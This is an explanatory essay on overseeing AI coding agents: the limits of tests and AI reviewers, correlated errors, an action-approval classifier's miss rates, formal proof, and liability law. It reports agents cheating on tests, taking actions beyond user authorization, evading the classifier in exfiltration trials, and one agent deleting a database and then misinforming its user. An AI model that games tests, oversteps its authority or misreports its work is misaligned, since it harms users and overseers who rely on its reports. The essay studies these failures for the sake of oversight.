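Shen and colleagues estimate that 16.7% of the Django fixes that pass the original tests are wrong, or 167 in every 1,000. If Opus 5.5 at high effort alone decided which of 1,000 such fixes to merge, and performed as it did in the Django study, it would reject 91 of the wrong ones and accept the other 76. It would also reject about 48 correct ones. The number of wrong fixes merged would fall by more than half, but about a third of the rejections would be mistakes, and someone would have to sort them out.

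Some of the apparent misses may have been reasonable approvals. An AI model judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked. The authors recommend that a person repeat this assessment.

Human reviewers also make both kinds of error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers fixed 39% of silent defects, though those were different defects. Evidence on false alarms comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It had four maintainers of public projects review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they approved only 68% (METR, 2026). The maintainers had no access to the usual automated checks, and some of their objections may have concerned style. Still, an AI reviewer that rejects 6% of correct fixes may raise no more false alarms than people do.

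In the 1,000-change benchmark, AI reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent only 8% of their steps running code. In one change to Selenium, a tool that controls web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the change's description both stated what the code was supposed to do.

The ticket shop's code matches its description, so even a careful comparison of the two would reveal no problem. A person still has to decide whether customers would want the ten-minute rule.

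### Passing the tests without doing the job

Passing a test suite shows only that the code works in the cases the tests cover. *Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example from Django. A change to a function that makes text safe to display on a web page required a matching change to a second function, which depends on the first and turns web addresses into links. The tests never ran the second function, so a fix that repaired only the visible symptom passed.

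*SWE-ABS* (2026) looked for such cases in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems widely used to compare coding agents. Its stricter tests run code that the original tests didn't run and check for mistakes that could pass them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the stricter tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 fixes that had passed before, or about 20%.

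Stricter tests can also reject good work. Before the main evaluation, the developers of the new tests found that they had added tests tied to one particular solution in 53 of the 500 problems, and they revised or removed those tests. OpenAI has found the same fault in tests from public projects, which programmers often write to confirm one specific change. Shen and colleagues rechecked the labels from the stricter tests for their 90 fixes and changed 11. Eight fixes labeled wrong were acceptable, and three labeled correct were wrong.

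Software maintainers judge changes on more than whether they pass automated tests. METR's four maintainers also reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests. After adjusting for how often the maintainers rejected human-written changes that had already been merged, METR found that they would not merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed. Some objections were about style rather than bugs. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not respond to feedback, so current agents working with a reviewer would probably do better.

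A test suite becomes a weaker guide as the program grows. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents built 30 systems, from a small data reader to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of individual features, but not a second set that combined those features as real users would. A program that met the written requirements would pass both sets.

Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many failed the hidden ones. For programs under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points. For programs over 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning an agent passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, and some small programs also had serious faults.

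Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent pursued test results at the expense of the real goal, but this seems too broad. They did find deliberate cheating, but an agent can also, without cheating, build two features that work separately and fail together. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as one would expect if many failures were ordinary mistakes.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) isolates the cheating by giving agents tasks in which the tests contradict the instructions, so any agent that passes must have cheated. Leading models often cheated, and stronger ones generally cheated more. A better agent may therefore make fewer honest mistakes but be more likely to satisfy a bad test, which makes it more important for a person, or at least a separate process, to control the tests. Even then, the tests would miss the ticket shop's fault if whoever wrote them relied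 on the same ten-minute rule.

### Approving an agent's actions

AI reviewers and tests check code, but an agent can also do damage while it works, for example by deleting a database. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model decides whether to allow or block the agent's actions. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks it.

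The table shows Anthropic's published error rates for a version running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer a recent model. "Overeager" actions are those Claude took beyond what the user had authorized.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 from Anthropic's staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

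The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. The first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions and nine dangerous ones, while the full system would block about 40 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones. A mistaken block usually does little harm, because the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and prompts the user.

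The 17% is uncertain because it rests on about nine misses among 52 actions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards. It omits overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier might be worse at catching.

People may still do worse than the classifier. In Anthropic's test with paid coders, 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command, although that test used different commands from the classifier's. Anthropic considers the classifier a substantial improvement for users who had turned off permission checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully approve each action. It calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

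In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. Users therefore still have to make clear what they have authorized. The classifier also does not check ordinary edits to a project's own files, which Anthropic leaves to later review. The ticket shop's ten-minute rule was such an edit, so auto mode would have let it through unchecked.

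### Two checkers that each miss 10%

Combining imperfect checks helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, 1% (10% of 10%) get past both when their misses are independent, and 10% when they miss exactly the same errors.

Between these extremes, the share of errors that both miss is 1% + 9% × *r*, where *r* is the correlation between their misses (0 if the misses are unrelated, 1 if they always coincide).

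| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.77 | 79 |
| 1 | 100 |

The table's two middle values come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The models were older, and mispredicting an event is different from overlooking a bug, so the table only illustrates how much correlation can matter.

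Models also tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably exceed 33% too. When more accurate models were wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even if they came from different companies. As models improve, each may therefore miss fewer errors but be less useful for checking the others.

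A majority vote among such models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. In code review, one reviewer who finds a bug is enough, but somebody then has to distinguish that finding from the false alarms.

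More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If two reviewers each independently reject 6% of good changes, a team that requires both to approve will reject almost 12% of them. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) found that additional AI reviewers caught more of the important bugs but raised more false alarms. An extra step that checked the findings reduced the false alarms but risked discarding real bugs.

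Evidence is mixed on whether different AI reviewers miss the same bugs. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), Osmani describes an engineer who ran four commercial AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. They flagged 617 places in the code, and 93.4% of those places were flagged by only one reviewer. The reviewers evidently notice different things, but a flagged place can be a false alarm, and the count leaves out any bugs that all four missed.

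The 1,000-change benchmark is a more direct test, and its results are less encouraging. The researchers had an AI agent combine reviews from three different models, which each caught between 55% and 59% of the bugs on their own. If the models' misses had been independent and the agent had kept every correct finding, the combined review would have caught over 90%. It caught about 60%, at roughly three and a half times the cost of a single review. Combining three reviews from the same model worked about as well. The agent may account for part of the shortfall, since it kept the list short and could have dropped correct findings.

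Human and AI reviewers seem to share fewer misses than two AI reviewers do. In the same benchmark, human reviewers missed 50% of the bugs and Claude Opus 5 missed 28.1%. Both missed 17.9% of the bugs, a correlation of about 0.17. That figure would have been about 14% if their misses had been independent, and 28.1% if people had also missed every bug that Opus 5 missed. Adding an AI reviewer to a human reader therefore helps almost as much as adding an independent checker would. This supports using AI as an additional reader, much as the Swedish mammography trial did, more than replacing the human with a second AI.

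Several versions of a program can also check each other. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by various agents and models in three programming languages. Each program ran on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent.

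Letting three programs vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible groups of three had no failures. But if the programs had failed independently, the average for a group would have been below one. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the written requirements. Adding programs or reviewers cannot correct a misunderstanding if they all work from the same unclear requirement.

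### Certainty without reading

A formal proof comes closest to removing errors without human reading. It is written in a language that lets a computer check every step, so it covers all possible cases instead of a chosen few. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's nontrivial zeros (the inputs where it equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions) have a real part of one half.

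*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the claimed proof had no accompanying paper, only source code in the proof language Lean. The code ran to 17 million lines. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it.

Mathematicians needed only a day to establish that a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was correct. The communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof on November 21 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors, and several checking programs had accepted the proof. Different people had written these programs in different languages, which makes a shared fault unlikely. Two of the programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

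Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes separate checks of all 175,187 files, which also found no errors. The November 22 version of his explanation for human readers is 265 pages long but still does not prove the main inequality the argument depends on. Mathematicians could therefore be certain that the hypothesis was true before they understood why.

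### Reading the statement

The computer checks established that the proof supports its conclusion, but not that the conclusion correctly states the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose someone had mistakenly written a statement about only the zeros with real part greater than one. The zeta function has no such zeros, so the statement would be true, easy to prove and useless. Every checking program would accept the proof, so their agreement can't rule out an error in the statement.

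People therefore have to read the statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities list its correctness as their first criterion. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Lean's library, where experts had examined it carefully, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, an anonymous web page, puts the statements of all the release's main results at just over twenty lines. That is very little reading compared with 17 million lines, and many experts can share it.

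Software could gain from formal proof in the same way, but its requirements are harder to state. Mathematicians have agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century, while the ticket shop's engineer had only a request to stop double charges. An agent could formally prove that the program never accepts two charges for the same amount on the same card within ten minutes. The proof would be valid, but customers would still lose their tickets unless someone thought to require a ticket for every confirmed payment.

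People are not especially good at judging such statements, either. In the experiment by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, programmers rejected only 49% of the incorrect assertions they saw. An engineer who reads a one-page statement instead of thousands of lines of code can give each line far more attention, but a mistake she misses will affect everything the proof covers.

*The Twenty Lines* uses a method that could help her, which is to remove clauses from the statement one at a time and examine what each had excluded. For the ticket shop, removing "within ten minutes" would leave a rule that never lets a customer pay the same amount twice with the same card. That is absurd, and it shows that the rule identifies double charges by amount when it should use the order number. An engineer could discover this in a few minutes without reading any code.

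## Laws and professional rules on who answers for AI decisions

Automated checks can catch errors that people miss, but they can't be held liable for the errors they let through. Laws and professional rules determine which people and firms must refund customers or answer to a court for those errors. These rules matter for oversight because someone who has to answer for a decision has more reason to examine it.

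Responsibility for a decision lies with whoever had the authority to make it. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm the decision causes or to accept a penalty. Explaining a decision means giving the actual reasons for it. The table shows how these can fall to different parties when the ticket shop delegates its rule on double charges.

| | An engineer writes the rule | An agent writes it and an engineer approves it |
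|---|---|---|
| Who chose ten minutes? | The engineer | The agent |
| Who is responsible for the decision? | The engineer | The engineer who merged it |
| Who owes customers a ticket or a refund? | The shop | The shop |
| Who can explain the choice? | The engineer | Possibly nobody |

The shop's liability is the same either way. But in the second case the engineer is responsible for a choice she may never have noticed, and she can explain it only if the agent left a record of its reasons. Asking the agent afterwards may not help because its answer may be wrong, as when Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that he could not restore his deleted database.

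### The moral crumple zone

When one party controls a system and another is responsible for it, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator who serves as a moral crumple zone instead absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

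One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline, although managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

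Certification rules can have a similar effect. Elish notes that after the crash of Air France 447, the autopilot counted as having worked correctly because the rules require only that it give the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. An engineer is in much the same position when a coding agent passes its tests and waits for approval.

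Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a computerized radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the fault, and that investigators had months to find the cause before the public heard of it. By this reasoning, the ticket shop's engineer is more likely to be blamed for an outage that starts minutes after she merges a change than for tickets that vanish over several months.

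Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, but the Uber crash in Tempe shows that courts can also focus on the operator. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber. One of them told the judge that the operator "had one job and one job only", while her lawyer argued that a crash was inevitable once Uber put her in the car without a second employee.

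The operator could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, so she was not a pure crumple zone. Her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program, not watching television. But she had not chosen to disable Volvo's emergency braking or remove the second operator. Those decisions also made the crash more likely, and no one faced criminal charges for them.

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

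The European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
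- stop the system safely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, especially power over the system and knowledge of it. It does much less to ensure that the overseer has the time or motivation. It also requires two competent people to separately verify any match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

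Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticize it for putting the duty on the wrong party. The provider that develops the system must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the organization that uses the system, partly because of how that organization arranges the work. The rule is also hard to enforce, because to prove that someone relied too much on an AI, an authority would often have to know what the right decision was.

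Awareness of automation bias may not be enough. Explaining it to Skitka's students did not help them notice events the aid had missed, and a silent defect is a similar problem.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and most software engineering falls outside it. High-risk systems are mainly safety components of regulated products and systems for sensitive purposes such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, so an agent that writes code for a ticket shop is not one. Article 14 also concerns oversight of a system while it is in use, so it does not itself require anyone to read the code that an agent wrote for a high-risk system.

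The EU has also postponed these duties through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026. For the sensitive purposes listed in the Act, the rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 but now apply from December 2, 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms. For AI in regulated products, they apply from August 2028, a year later than planned. The EU's stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

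The amendments also narrow some duties. A system counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes AI that serves only convenience, automation or better performance. Firms must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. The EU is also moving the high-risk requirements for machinery into the separate machinery regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*), so engineers who build machines will have to look there for their oversight duties.

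### Liability for defective software in Europe

The AI Act sets rules that firms must follow before any harm occurs. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation after harm. It counts software, including AI, as a product, so the manufacturer of defective software must compensate people injured by it, even if the manufacturer was not careless.

The directive applies to products that firms place on the market after December 8, 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Each EU country must first write it into national law, and by August only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on December 4. People can't normally use a directive to sue a private company until national law adopts it, so the new rules may start late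 in some countries.

Liability without fault gives a firm a reason to ship fewer defects, but not necessarily to have people read code. The firm is equally liable for a defect whether it read every line or none, and it could decide that better tests are a cheaper way to avoid defects. Leaving the code unread is no excuse, though. Manufacturers can often escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered, but the test is the state of scientific and technical knowledge, not whether the manufacturer looked.

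The directive also increases the financial risk for manufacturers that cannot explain their products. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. But she can ask the court for relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds. If technical difficulties make proof excessively hard, the court may require her to show only that a defect was likely. A firm with clear records of its design decisions and reviews would be better placed to answer such a claim than one whose AI agents recorded no reasons for their decisions.

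The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data that isn't used professionally. It does not cover lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out. A patient injured by faulty medical software could claim, but a customer whose concert ticket vanished would have to rely on other law, such as her contract with the shop. The directive would not cover the loss of Lemkin's database of business contacts either.

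It is less clear whether the company that made the coding agent could be liable. The directive extends liability to manufacturers of defective components, but an agent that writes a program is not obviously a component of that program.

Another gap concerns AI systems that are not yet on the market. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses recent incidents and asks who answers for harm during testing. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that one Green member wanted them to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That reply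 is weaker on compensation, because the Act mostly sets duties for firms and does not give injured people a general right to damages.

### "The AI did it" in California

In California, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Lawmakers passed this rule, Civil Code section 1714.46, as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

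California's law barring defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously may change few verdicts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which this defence had succeeded. Its one example of an attempt comes from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but a tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

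Under the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), claimants still have to prove their case, and defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and who else was at fault. Two business groups had feared that courts would read the bill as excluding evidence on these points. Lawmakers amended it in September 2025 to clarify what defendants may still argue.

AB 316 may help oversight mainly by removing a reason for firms not to review AI decisions. If firms could blame an autonomous agent, a firm whose engineers had read and approved a harmful change might be worse off in court than one whose engineers had not read it. Under the law, the ticket shop can't escape liability by showing that no person chose the ten-minute rule.

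### What vendors' contracts cover

The software developer Randall argues in *Someone still has to sign it* that a firm liable to its customers usually can't recover the money from the company that sold it the agent. Several large vendors promise to defend customers against claims that AI-written code infringes someone's intellectual property, subject to conditions and caps, but Randall finds none that covers the cost of incorrect code. He does not quote the contracts, so a firm would need to check its own.

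His explanation is that a vendor can estimate how often copyright claims will arise and limit what it pays, but the cost of a defect depends on the customer's business, which the vendor neither controls nor knows well. One customer could lose an hour of work and another could lose $5 million because of the same faulty line of code.

ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from its AI agent with the client. Reed Smith notes that companies cannot use a contract to exclude or reduce their liability for harms the EU directive covers. The directive does not cover lost money, so the contract matters much more for those losses.

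Under these terms, the firm that uses the agent has most of the financial incentive to check its work. That firm knows best which errors would be expensive, but the vendor can do more to reduce the agent's errors. A vendor that paid even a small share of the losses would have a stronger reason to find out where its agent fails.

### Seals and signatures

In the United States, engineers who design bridges and buildings have a personal duty that most software engineers don't. A licensed engineer may put her seal on the plans only if she was in "responsible charge" of the work. The model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which many states follow, defines this as direct control and personal supervision.

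The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers applied this duty to AI in Case 24-02, which concerned an engineer who used AI for a report and for design documents. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but reviewed the design documents only briefly, and the client found wrong dimensions and missing safety features in them. The board found that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of the design, though it did not object to the use of AI as such. Under this standard, an engineer who approves a finished result must also have supervised how it was produced.

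The standard has little direct effect on software. NCEES stopped offering its licensing exam for software engineers in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Most states also exempt many manufacturers' engineers from licensing, so even physical products often reach customers without an engineer's seal.

Some software projects have their own rules. The Linux kernel project requires each contribution to have a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code, not that the code works. AI agents may not add this line, because only a person can legally certify it. Whoever submits AI-assisted code must review it and take full responsibility for it.

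Companies face similar requirements from auditors. Randall examines SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two widely used security standards, and concludes that compliance depends on who approved a change, not who wrote it. An auditor looks for one named identity on the change and a different one on the approval. An agent that merges work from a shared account, with no person answerable for it, would fail this check. Standards for avionics, medical devices and cars go further, requiring firms to trace each requirement through to the code and its tests and to name the engineers responsible.

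A named approver does not have to approve each change separately. Many teams let a program update the outside code they depend on whenever the tests pass. Randall argues that the accountable decision was made earlier, when someone wrote and approved the rule for those updates. He thinks firms may eventually approve whole processes this way, though he has little confidence in the prediction. Oversight would remain effective only if someone kept measuring how many defects the process lets through.

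Randall also worries that the signature "migrates to whoever has the least standing to refuse it," because an approver takes the blame if a change fails and gains nothing if it works. This would create a moral crumple zone inside the firm. Amazon's March 2026 rule instead pushed approval towards senior engineers, who have more standing to refuse but less time to read the changes.

### Whether required oversight protects anyone

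*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government and finds that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for them.

Requiring human review of an AI system could lead to more harm than banning the system if the regulator overestimates how many errors the reviewer will catch. Suppose a regulator will accept a system that makes no more than two harmful errors per 1,000 decisions. The system makes five, but the regulator approves it on the assumption that a human reviewer will catch 60% of them, which would leave two. If the reviewer catches only 10%, 4.5 remain. Without the reviewer, the regulator would have rejected the system and avoided these errors.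 The reviewer may also take the blame for errors she had little chance of catching.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. An engineering firm could adopt the evidence requirement by planting known defects and measuring how many its reviewers catch before it counts review as a safeguard.

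Some of Green's evidence about people's limits applies to engineering too, since programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most silent defects. But a code reviewer can run the code, test it and spend a day on it, which many officials who see an algorithm's recommendation can't do. His argument is strongest against a rule that requires only a signature.

The main reply to Green's objection is that liability gives someone a reason to check. The California committee argues that the risk of liability motivates firms to invest in testing and monitoring. In terms of the checking rule, liability raises the reviewer's or the firm's share of the loss. This answers only part of the objection, because a person can have a strong reason to find a defect without knowing where to look.

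Holding the firm liable is more promising than holding the reviewer liable. A firm can reduce the size of changes, limit what agents can access, write better tests or give reviewers more time. A reviewer who is personally liable can do few of these things and may refuse to approve anything unfamiliar, which would prevent some errors but also block many good changes.

### Evidence that rules change behaviour

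It is too early to know whether the new laws make people check more carefully. The EU directive is about to apply, Article 14 will not apply until December 2027, and AB 316 is less than a year old. AB 316 also removes a defence that had apparently never worked.

Rules about approval seem to shape products. Randall points out that GitHub's limits on who can approve its agent's work match the separation of duties that auditors look for. The products therefore make it easier to have a second person sign off on a change, but they can't ensure that this person reads it.

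The evidence on whether accountability improves checking is less encouraging. Accountability reduced errors in only some laboratory experiments, apparently depending on what people had to answer for. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers of safety-critical systems reported reviewing most types of agent action less carefully than other respondents did, even though they presumably face stricter rules and higher liability. Boeing's employees had a formal duty to the regulator but did not pass on what they knew about the 737 MAX.

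The delays in Europe could allow a better test of liability's effect. If firms that sell mainly in countries with the new law start testing or reviewing more than similar firms elsewhere, liability is a likely cause. Large firms would be less useful to compare, since they sell across the EU and will probably prepare for the strictest country.

### Proposals for AI laboratories

The companies that develop AI also delegate engineering to it, including work on the next models. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, these companies must divide responsibility for managing the most serious risks among four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people in these roles must have enough staff, money, computing power and access to information, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*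 (2026). This makes it harder for a company to leave a risk without an owner, but it does not limit how much the company may delegate to AI.

Some employees want such limits. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A company that slows down alone to keep people involved may fall behind its rivals, and an international effort would address that problem.

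Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law for leading AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

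Evaluators inside a company could review its work independently and with better access than an outside inspector has. But evaluators who depend on the company for their pay or careers might hesitate to delay its schedule, as happened at Boeing, so it matters who employs them and whom they report to.

The value of the wait depends on how fast testing reveals a model's flaws. If each day of testing has a 1% chance of exposing a particular flaw, 60 days would have a 45% chance of exposing it, and 90 days a 60% chance. The wait would do little about a flaw that appears only once the model starts the work, but it would still give people time to study the new model before they have to judge its code.

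David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. The concern has some basis, because a large company can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a small one. But the plan is for frontier companies, and the wait would most disadvantage whichever of them had the strongest model. Much would depend on who decided which companies and models the law covers.

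Companies that slow down voluntarily face a different legal risk. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. A waiting period set by law would largely avoid this problem because each company would be following a rule, not making a deal with its rivals.
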